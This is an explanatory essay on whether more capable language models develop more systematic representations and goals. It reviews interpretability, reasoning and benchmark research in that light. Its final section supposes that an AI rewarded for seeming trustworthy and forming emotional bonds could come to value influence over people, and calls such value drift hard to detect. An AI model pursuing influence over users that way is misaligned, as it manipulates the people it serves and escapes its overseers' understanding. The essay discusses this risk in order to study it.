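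The explanation is mostly geometry. If we fit ν directions into m dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two of them is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

This gives 0.25 for three directions in a plane, as above. For 50,000 directions, it gives about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00023 in 4,000, so quadrupling the width cuts the minimum to about a quarter.

Liu and colleagues report that four families of real language models fit this pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that the loss in these models fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91 (±0.04 in the exponent), close to the predicted 1/m. It also notes that the overlap measurements come from the model's last step, which turns activation patterns into scores for words. These measurements don't show whether interference explains the loss in the rest of the network.

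### Do larger models have less reason to merge concepts?

If separate representations interfere less in a wider model, a larger model loses less by representing "small", "petit" and "小" separately. This would be a problem for Ngo's view, because making models larger would remove one of the pressures towards systematicity.

That is true, but the formula also implies that merging concepts reduces interference very little at any realistic width. Suppose a model with 1,000 dimensions stores 50,000 concepts separately in each of three languages, using 150,000 directions. The minimum squared overlap is about 0.00099. Merging the three versions of every concept would lower it only to 0.00098, because once there are far more directions than dimensions, the minimum depends almost entirely on the width. So crowding gives models little reason to merge concepts, at least if they arrange their directions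 efficiently. The small-network results can't settle whether crowding leads to merging, since Liu and colleagues assumed features that had nothing in common to merge.

A better reason for merging is that it helps a model learn from limited data. Suppose a model reads a hundred times as much English as Finnish. If it has one concept of smallness for both languages, what it learns about small things from English will also improve its predictions in Finnish. Extra width doesn't remove this advantage. This advantage might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. If models merged concepts only for lack of room, we would expect the smaller model to share more.

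This reason has limits too. A model trained on plenty of Finnish text could learn the Finnish concept separately, and training may not reward a model for combining two concepts it has already learned separately.

### Family trees of concepts

Ngo's definition requires a hierarchy, and researchers have found something like one in the geometry of language models. Many of them think that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Park and colleagues (2025) proposed that the model represents what distinguishes dogs from other animals by a direction perpendicular to the one for animals. Roughly, we get

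dog = animal + (what makes it a dog)

where the two parts are at right angles. Replacing the dog part with a cat part then leaves the animal part unchanged. If the model has learned to predict "breathes" from the animal part, it will predict it for dogs, cats and any new creature that it recognises as an animal. A model that worked like this would have a small piece of Ngo's hierarchy, because it could derive many facts about particular animals from a few facts about animals in general.

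Whether models use the geometry in this way is a separate question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues studied only the last step of the model and only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. Their method can't handle the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, for example, because his name takes more than one token. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites earlier evidence that some concepts need several dimensions rather than a single direction.

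There is also a much simpler explanation for the family tree. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces it to how often words appear near one another. Suppose we score how similar the company of any two words is. Dog and cat score 0.6, as do oak and elm, while an animal and a tree score 0.2 and each word scores 1 with itself. A standard technique called principal component analysis looks for the contrasts that account for most of the differences between words. We can calculate how much each contrast accounts for:

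| Contrast | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Animals against trees | 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Dog against cat | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Oak against elm | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 |

The broad division comes first and the finer ones follow. The directions are also perpendicular, because this technique always makes them so. The program doesn't need labels identifying dogs and cats as animals.

The pattern appears both in large language models and in word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. This helps Ngo's case in one way, because it shows that a hierarchy can develop by default. But word2vec has the hierarchy even though it can't hold a conversation or solve a problem, so the presence of a hierarchy is weak evidence of how intelligent a system is. To support Ngo's claim, we would need evidence that the hierarchy becomes more accurate, or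 that models derive more from it, as models improve.

This kind of hierarchy also lacks what made the ranger's theory valuable. She can use a field guide that sorts animals into families to guess that an unfamiliar weasel eats meat. But she needs the theory of evolution to explain why there are families and to predict what happens when an animal's circumstances differ from those of its relatives.

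### Do capable models become alike?

If there were one best way to organise knowledge of the world, we might expect capable models to converge on it. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, whose name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. The hypothesis treats a photograph and its caption as two partial records of the same reality. It holds that as models get larger, those trained on images and those trained on text come to represent that reality in the same way.

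To test this, researchers can show photographs to a vision model and give their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they list, say, the ten others with the closest activation patterns, do the same for its caption, and count the items that appear on both lists. They can also compare all the distances or similarities at once, often with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if the similarities between all pairs of items are the same in both models, up to a change of scale.

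Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on such tests even if they have nothing in common. One problem is width. Patterns with many dimensions have more ways to match by accident, so the score that CKA gives to unrelated models grows with their width relative to the number of items. In the simplest case, where both models have width d and produce pure noise on n items, it is roughly

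d / (n + d)

With 1,000 items, two models of width 100 that output only noise score about 0.09, and two of width 1,000 score about 0.5. Counting shared neighbours largely avoids this problem, because two unrelated models will agree on about 1% of the ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 items, whatever their width.

Deeper models are also more likely to appear similar by chance. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. That means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

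Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling which caption went with which photograph, so that a picture of a bridge might be paired with a sentence about a cat. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, on many such shuffles to find how high a score chance alone could produce. They then set any real score at or below that threshold to zero and rescaled the rest.

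After this correction, the apparent convergence on overall measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Vision and language models still agreed significantly on which items were close neighbours, but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are near each other. Another re-analysis, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), uses the same kind of correction to compare measures of relational structure with measures based on distance, and summarises its finding in its subtitle as "Structure over Geometry".

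Even complete agreement between models wouldn't show that they were systematic. Two programs that each analyse the table of scores for dog, cat, oak and elm will find the same contrasts because they have the same data. They will agree on which items are neighbours, but neither will be able to work out any facts about elms.

The agreement between vision and language models is harder to attribute to shared training data, since one learned from pixels and the other from words. It suggests that both have learned something about the world, such as that boats are often found in harbours. But a model can learn which things occur together without learning why. Similarity scores would look the same whether two models shared only these associations or had discovered the same principles behind them.

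### A shared workspace

Research on the efficiency of languages suggests that systematic codes have an advantage when many parts of a system have to communicate through a narrow channel. In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence that large language models contain such a channel, introduced in *A global workspace in language models* and detailed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared workspace whose contents are available to all of them.

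Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. They calculated how a slight change to the activation pattern h at layer ℓ would affect the pattern in the last layer, for the current word and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h_ℓ

This method is called the Jacobian lens. Combined with the model's last step, it gives a direction for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activation pattern in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that word at some point.

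The lens can show concepts that the model uses but doesn't output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing France with China in the same way correctly changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 such tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength.

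The workspace is narrow. Typically about 25 of the lens's directions are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the mood of a text or answer multiple-choice questions. But on analogies, translation and questions that take several steps, it did much worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5, which is a smaller model. So much of the larger model's advantage on these tasks seems to come from the workspace.

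The workspace also counts as a default in Ngo's sense, because nobody designed it and it is present before the developers train the model to behave as an assistant. However, some caution is needed about what the lens detects, because Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that it favours directions with certain mathematical properties, including in a toy network. They take no position on whether those properties amount to a workspace.

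### The workspace in weaker and stronger models

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Sonnet 4.5 and compared models only incidentally. On 50 questions like the one about the spider, swapping the unspoken concept for another produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the largest of the three. Larger models also tended to be better at holding a concept in the workspace when told to think about it while copying an unrelated sentence.

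This is weak evidence that the workspace becomes more reliable with ability. The first result shows no improvement from Sonnet to Opus, and a swap can fail simply because the lens describes a model's concepts badly. The researchers say they don't know how the workspace scales with model size, or whether small models have one.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers a wider range of sizes, with 23 models from five families. It compares the parts of their representations that the lens picks out, using a version of CKA corrected for width. It compares layers at the same relative depth, which avoids selecting pairs that match by chance. Similarity between families rose by about 0.05 for every tenfold increase in the size of both models, with most of the increase below a billion weights. This fits the idea that models converge as they grow, but the convergence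 seems to level off far below Chinchilla's 70 billion weights, and similarity between models doesn't show that their representations are systematic.

Perhaps the most informative experiment for Ngo's claim is one that Gurnee and colleagues ran on eight passages of text. It resembles changing one of the ranger's beliefs to see what else she revises. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. When questioned, the model identified the passage's language as French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. The single replacement changed all three answers without anyone having to point out how they were connected.

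However, when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The processes that continue a text evidently used their own record of the language instead of the workspace. So a model can have a central place for sharing information and still hold two conflicting versions of the same fact. Even the conclusions that did change came from separately stored facts, such as that Hugo wrote in French and that France used the franc, rather than from a general principle. The workspace only determined which of these facts the model retrieved.

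## Can more capable models derive facts they were not taught?

If an agent's knowledge forms the kind of hierarchy Ngo describes, the agent should be able to work out facts it was not taught, as the park ranger can predict how an unfamiliar species will behave. Researchers can test for this ability without looking inside a model, by teaching it some facts and asking for others that follow from them. But a model can pass some of these tests without a hierarchy, and fail others despite having one.

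### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Newton later found a law from which the ellipses follow, along with a great deal else:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. In Ngo's hierarchy, Newton's law would sit above Kepler's. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned the law behind them.

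Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, until it could predict each planet's next position almost perfectly. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stayed where it was.

They then trained the model further to output the strength of the force on a planet. It learned from about 9,000 systems and had to predict the forces in 1,000 others, given the true force at two moments in each. The model needed those two values because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so a model can't work out the mass from the motion. The masses stay the same within an orbit, so with those values the model only had to know how the force changes with distance.

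Finally, for each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that described the model's answers.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't include distance, so they imply that the force on a planet is the same wherever it is. The model probably hadn't learned any of these laws, since a search program has to return a formula even when no simple one fits. But the results suggest that the model wasn't using one law for every system.

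To check that the task was possible, Vafa and colleagues gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a much simpler program, which predicted each force from the two most similar cases in its data. The search recovered Newton's law from that program's answers in all five samples, even though the program contained no law of gravity. So a network could pass this test by representing the right variables, without deriving anything from a principle. Failure is more informative, because it suggests that the network didn't have those variables in a form it could use. A hierarchy of physical laws would have to be built on those variables.

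A second experiment helps explain how a model can predict so well with so little understanding. The researchers trained networks on records of the board game Othello, and the networks' top predictions were nearly always legal moves. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. The original training had rewarded the network only for distinctions that affected the next move.

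### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the first team had encoded positions. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The symbols started out with random representations, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it never learned this properly. In its internal map, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't calculate gravity.

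The second team fed in coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the networks would tolerate small errors. When a network was given the last 100 positions, its model resembled Kepler's, and the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the forces less well. When it was given only the last two, its model was closer to Newton's, and they could read the forces almost perfectly, but the ellipse less well.

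An ordinary transformer can therefore represent forces, but this result does not fit Ngo's view well. The network with the long memory had the less fundamental representation, yet it made better predictions because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. The researchers got the Newtonian representation by shortening the network's memory.

It also isn't surprising that a network with two positions to go on represents forces. If the time between positions is a short interval Δt, the next position is roughly

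r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms just continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the acceleration is the only other thing the network has to work out. The sun also had the same mass in every simulation, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force.

Large language models have an advantage over these networks because they have read Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading models of mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from a planet's orbit, along with the true force at ten of them, but labelled the forces only as "outcomes". The models had no limit on how long they could reason, yet most of their predictions were poor. They had learned the principle but failed to identify where it applied. The test covered only five solar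 systems, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

Models do somewhat better when they know they are looking for a law and can run experiments. *NewtonBench* (2025) sets 324 tasks with altered laws of physics, which a model can't recall from training. It describes the ability of 11 language models to discover these laws as "clear but fragile".

### Facts that work in only one direction

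Deriving something from a principle usually takes several steps, but early language models had trouble with even the simplest inferences from what they had learned. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". In one example from that experiment, described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model learned that the invented celebrity Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". When the researchers asked about such facts in reverse, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

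*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of words and word fragments, because most facts are rare. Also training models on text in reverse order greatly reduced it. The type of training matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, which predicts the next word, got 0%.

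A model can pass a reversal test without systematic representations if it stores each fact twice, once in each direction. Reverse training may do little more than encourage this duplication. A model that fails the test, though, evidently doesn't have a single record of the fact that it can use in both directions.

### Two steps without writing anything down

Suppose a model has learned that Anna's closest friend is Boris and that Boris was born in 1990. To work out when Anna's closest friend was born, it has to identify Boris, the bridge between the two facts, and then recall his birth year. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. They often make the model answer immediately, so that it can't write down "Boris" first.

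A model can answer correctly without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, but a model might guess this because her name and that country often appear in the same texts. They therefore excluded questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training.

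Early models often failed two-hop questions even when they could answer each part separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that a model may find the bridge, which is the answer to the first part, but not use it in its later layers. One possible reason is that a network processes its layers in a fixed order. If the bridge is Boris and the model identifies him in layer 20 but stores his birthday in layer 10, it can't go back. It would need a second copy of his birthday in a later layer, so success on two-hop questions may require a less tidy memory. If the model writes "Boris" down, the name becomes part of its input and passes through every layer, including layer 10.

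More recent models do much better. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026) tested them on a new set of questions about real facts. "CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
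|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For example, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named the flower of the US state whose number in order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. To do this, the model has to get from Pushkin to 37, then to Nebraska, then to the goldenrod. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from tests in which Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no useful information, but they let the model do more computation before answering, and they raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and thinks there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning took place.

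Every model tested was at or near chance on four steps. If Gemini 3 Pro had lost accuracy at the same rate from three steps to four as from two to three, it would have scored about 19%. The steeper drop suggests that the model runs out of layers for another step, although the questions might also get harder in other ways.

Models are much better at recalling several independent facts than at recalling a fact that depends on others. On sums such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168), Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number was the total, their scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%.

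### Old facts and new ones

These results might overstate how general the ability is, because states, elements and Nobel Prizes appear in many contexts in the models' training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to rule out memorised answers. The models it tested, including GPT-4o, couldn't combine two invented facts in a single step, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

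In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For one group of these people, the training text also included two-step facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the most effective training, the smallest model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people in this group whom the researchers had left out of its final training. For people who had appeared only in ordinary biographies, it could recall most of the separate facts but scored about 1% on two-step questions. The researchers conclude that the model had learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

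Their largest model had only 774 million weights, and it did no better than one with 124 million in the comparison they made. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that much larger models can still do poorly at this even when the prompt contains all the facts. The researchers gave the models three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the other three. After training on a trillion words and word fragments, models with 8 billion weights still couldn't reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing.

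By contrast, Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could follow two or three steps perfectly when he put a table of the facts for each step in the prompt and repeated the problem. The tests differ a lot, but together they suggest that the ability to chain facts develops late and then improves greatly. A model needs some compositional systematicity to pass on new combinations of facts, because it has to treat the answer to one question as the subject of another. It doesn't need a hierarchy of principles, because the facts it chains, such as Pushkin's age and a fact about Nebraska, don't have to explain each other.

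### Changing one fact

A ranger who learns that two squirrels aren't sisters should also reconsider whether they will give alarm calls for each other. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tests whether language models make similar updates. Researchers alter a model so that it gives a new answer to one question, then ask it about facts that depend on that answer. If the new answer puts the footballer Messi on a different team, the model's answers about his league and country of residence may also need to change. Similarly, the model's answer about the Colosseum's location should change if Rome is moved to France.

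According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), early studies found that edited models did worst on consequences that took two steps, and that their performance fell further as the number of steps increased. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) links these failures to how models store facts. Suppose g_A is the list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on fact A, and g_B is the same for fact B. If a training step lowers the loss on A, it changes the loss on B by about

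−η (g_A · g_B)

where η is the step size and the dot means that we multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. If g_A is (3, 4) and g_B is (4, 3), the total is 24, so learning A also helps the model learn B. If g_B is (4, −3), the total is 0 and B stays the same. The similarity of these lists was a strong indicator of whether an edit would spread. But facts can depend on each other logically without having similar lists, and the reverse is also true. Edits sometimes spread too far, and they often failed to carry over correctly to negative statements or to other languages.

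A model could pass this test by working out the Colosseum's country from Rome's each time someone asks, which would be a small example of a hierarchy. A model that fails might still have a hierarchy but store the Colosseum's country separately because this is quicker. The ranger also keeps copies of many facts she could derive, and those copies would stay the same if someone secretly altered one of her beliefs. To find out whether the model could rederive the fact, we would have to tell it about the change and give it time to think. *RIPPLECOT* tries something like this, using examples of written reasoning to help edits spread.

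### New combinations at larger scale

Few of these tests isolate the effect of scale, but Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied it directly in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained standard networks on some combinations of a task's parts and tested them on others. Increasing the data and the size of the network was enough for the networks to succeed on the new combinations.

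There is an important condition, which is that the training tasks must cover enough of the possible combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about networks that process images. It finds that the variety of the data matters, and that more data alone isn't enough. As training covers more combinations, the networks have to represent each one as a sum of parts:

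blue circle = blue + circle

With this arrangement, a network that has learned about blue squares, red squares and red circles can work out what a blue circle should be:

blue circle = blue square − red square + red circle

For 10 colours and 10 shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations would in principle be enough to determine all 100. But a network that has seen only those 19 could also store each one separately and do just as well in training. Separate storage takes more resources as the network sees more combinations, and larger training sets have the same effect on networks learning modular addition.

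Unlike most of the other tests, these experiments connect behaviour with representation. When networks succeeded on new combinations, a simple linear probe could recover the parts of the task from their activations. Redhardt and colleagues also found that their measure of how well the probe recovers these parts is related to when image generators fail to combine familiar concepts. This is some of the best evidence that greater scale can produce more systematic representations by default, though it supports compositional systematicity rather than a hierarchy of principles.

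### Finding the rule in a puzzle

ARC-AGI is a series of tests in which the solver has to discover rules. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red, and then apply the same rule to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, so memorised facts are little help. People take about five minutes per puzzle in the second version, ten times as long as in the first.

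The best AI systems scored 3.0% in May 2025, when *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) presented the second version of the test in detail. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November, according to results published by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that about 75% of the people who try any given puzzle solve it. The best models have clearly become much better at finding simple rules behind unfamiliar examples.

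Some of the improvement may come from checking guesses rather than from more orderly knowledge. A solver can propose a rule, test it on the pairs in the puzzle, and try again if the rule fails. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated refinement of this kind as the defining theme of 2025. A system with a 3% chance of finding the right rule on each independent attempt would find it at least once in 100 attempts about 95% of the time.

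But more guessing can't be the whole explanation, because the price of solving a puzzle has fallen. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the first version of the test at $11.64 per puzzle, while o3 had cost $4,500 per puzzle a year earlier. The newer models are probably making better guesses. Even so, a system only has to build the right rule for each puzzle to score well, so a high score doesn't show how the rest of its knowledge fits together.

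### Order in the notes

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what each action does. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reports that the models scored below 1%. They could identify what an action did in one place but couldn't turn it into a general rule, and they sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked.

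GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was very different. ARC Prize lists its score as 99.95%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra described the games with compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is close to what Ngo has in mind, because the model could use a few rules to predict many situations, although it worked out the rules while playing.

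A model that reasons well in writing may therefore need less order in its weights. Suppose a model stores Newton's law in one place and Kepler's ellipses in another, with no connection between them. If it can write out a page of mathematics, it can derive the ellipses from the law, so training puts less pressure on it to connect them internally. Claude Opus 4.5 is newer and generally more capable than Opus 4, but it did worse on Greenblatt's two-step questions without written reasoning. This is only one pair of models, and Anthropic hasn't published their sizes, so something else could explain the difference. Greenblatt's other results suggest the opposite, since the newer models in his table were much better at combining facts without writing anything down.

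Written reasoning also can't fully replace systematic internal representations, because a model still has to find the right principle. The models that Vafa and colleagues tested had learned Newton's law and had unlimited time to write out their reasoning, but most of their predictions were poor.

Whether a model's notes count towards Ngo's claim depends on whether we treat them as part of the agent. If we do, GPT-6 Astra became more systematic as it worked out each game. If the agent is only the network, it was more systematic only while the notes were in its context, and it started each game with the same weights.

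## Do goals become more systematic as well as beliefs?

The theory of evolution changed what the park ranger expects of her animals, but not necessarily what she wants for them. Suppose she has always wanted to nurse injured squirrels, keep dogs away from the badger sett and stop people picking the orchids. She could go on wanting each of these for its own sake, or she could come to see them all as ways of keeping the park's wild species healthy. In the second case, she might start leaving injured squirrels for the hawk to eat.

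Ngo calls this kind of change value systematization. *Value systematization* defines it as a process in which an agent learns to represent its old values as special cases of simpler, broader values. He compares it to physicists coming to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people and ends up caring mainly about total welfare. Milder cases are more common, such as someone whose separate worries about harm to nature turn into a general commitment to the environment.

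An AI system might go through something similar. If training rewarded it for appearing trustworthy and forming emotional bonds with users, it might come to value influence over people in general. If training rewarded obedience and human morality, it might come to value doing what people would want under ideal conditions. Ngo therefore doesn't think systematization is always bad, but he thinks it is hard to predict or detect.

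### Are goals enough like beliefs?

Ngo extends his claim to goals partly because goals and beliefs are hard to separate. The ranger's goal of fencing off the sett is roughly a belief that a fence would be good for the badgers. Even a goal that serves no further goal is roughly a belief that achieving it would be good, with "good" left vague. If an agent stores its goals as beliefs like these, whatever organises its beliefs may organise its goals too.

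Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related point mathematically in 2024. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

where P(w) is the probability of a possible world w, and U(a, w) is how good the outcome of a would be in that world. Only the products matter, so we can double some of the probabilities, halve the matching utilities, and leave every choice the same.

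For example, Ada thinks there is a 1/2 chance of rain. Getting wet would reduce her happiness by 10 units, and carrying an umbrella would reduce it by 4. Her expected loss is 5 if she leaves the umbrella at home and 4 if she takes it, so she takes it. Ben thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, a probability of 2/3, but he minds everything half as much as Ada does when it rains. His expected loss is 2/3 × 5 ≈ 3.3 if he leaves the umbrella at home and 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 4 ≈ 2.7 if he takes it. Both figures are two-thirds of Ada's, so he will always make the same choice as she does.

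We can't tell from their choices who is more pessimistic and who cares more about rain. But this doesn't show that beliefs and goals change for the same reasons. A long run of dry days would count against Ben's forecast, but no amount of weather could show that he should mind getting wet more. Ngo accepts this difference, describing belief systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and fitting the data, and value systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values.

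Ngo's other reason is that systematic goals are useful in many of the same ways as systematic beliefs, for example in settling conflicts. He adds that an agent that pursues its goals hard will seek out cases that those goals don't clearly cover. A ranger who casually likes having wild animals around never has to define "wild animal", but if she tries to get as many as possible into the park, she will soon have to decide whether to count captive-bred otters, fertilised eggs, and foxes that visit only at night. This is a good reason to expect more capable agents to have more use for principles, since they can reach more cases that their old goals didn't cover. But they could also decide those cases arbitrarily, or by comparing them with familiar ones.

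People systematize some values much more than others. Ngo points out that we rarely feel the need to systematize our taste in food, and he warns against assuming that AI systems will treat their values as people treat morality. Education also seems to affect how much people systematize their values. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people a story about a man who did something disgusting but harmless with a dead chicken. Among students at the University of Pennsylvania, 73% thought it was permissible, mostly because nobody had been hurt. Theirs was the only one of his 12 groups in which a majority thought so. When he asked working-class adults a few blocks away why it was wrong, many were baffled that he needed a reason. The students may simply have learned to apply one principle everywhere, as physics students learn to sort problems by physical law.

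### Does a shorter description change the goal?

A critic of Ngo's argument objected that an agent can find a shorter way to describe its goal without changing the goal. Suppose an AI has to choose a number from 1 to 10, and its goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Once it becomes more intelligent and learns the concept of an even number, it can represent its goal as choosing an even number, but it will still accept exactly the same numbers.

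Specifying an arbitrary set of numbers from 1 to 10 takes 10 bits, one for whether each number belongs. If "even" is one of 16 concepts equally available to the AI, specifying it takes only 4 bits, which saves 6. The critic argues that we can learn about the AI's concepts from this saving, but nothing about what it wants. A trivial goal, such as filling the universe with tiny shapes, would be simple in a different sense, and the argument includes no reason for the AI to adopt it.

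Comparisons across species seem to support the critic's view. Another commenter observed that a dog's goals look more complex than a single-celled paramecium's, and a person's more complex than a dog's. The critic also felt that becoming wiser had made him more aware of the complexity of the things he cared about.

Ngo replied with the case of someone who believes the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. When she learns that the earth is round, she can't just translate her goal into her new concepts. To represent the edge of the earth, she would have to imagine a world in which physics is wrong and every photograph from space is fake. She would more naturally adapt the goal, perhaps to going into space, reaching one of the poles, or pushing back the frontiers of exploration. Each is simple in her new ontology, but none is what she originally wanted.

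He thinks the same happens, less dramatically, when a concept turns out to be messy, as with the gear that keeps swapping atoms. Someone who cares about air and learns that it is a mixture might start to care about gases in general, so that she doesn't have to decide exactly which mixtures count as air.

The disagreement came down to how much an agent loses when it translates a goal. Let G be the old goal and f the translation into the new ontology. The critic accepted that f might turn several old goals into the same new one. But he expected those old goals to be nearly identical, which he wrote as

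f⁻¹[f(G)] ≈ G

The left side stands for all the old goals that would have become the same new goal as G. For the even numbers, there is only one such goal. For "going into space", they might include reaching the edge of the earth, touching the dome of the sky and visiting the gods who live above it, which are very different goals. Ngo called this a substantive disagreement, and neither persuaded the other.

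Each example depends on whether the old concepts survive. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 still exist after the AI learns about evenness, but someone who learns that the earth is round can no longer believe it has an edge. So we can reasonably expect a goal to change when an agent gives up the concepts that defined it. But this only shows that the agent has to repair or abandon the goal. "Going into space" isn't obviously simpler for an astronomer than "reaching the edge" was for a believer in a flat earth, and it doesn't unify several of her current goals under one principle.

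The even-numbers example is also less clear-cut if the AI later has to choose from the numbers 1 to 20. The number 12 isn't on its old list but fits its new description. The AI might decide that it wanted even numbers all along, or that it wanted even numbers up to 10. Switching to the shorter description could therefore change what the AI does in new cases, even though it made no difference in familiar ones.

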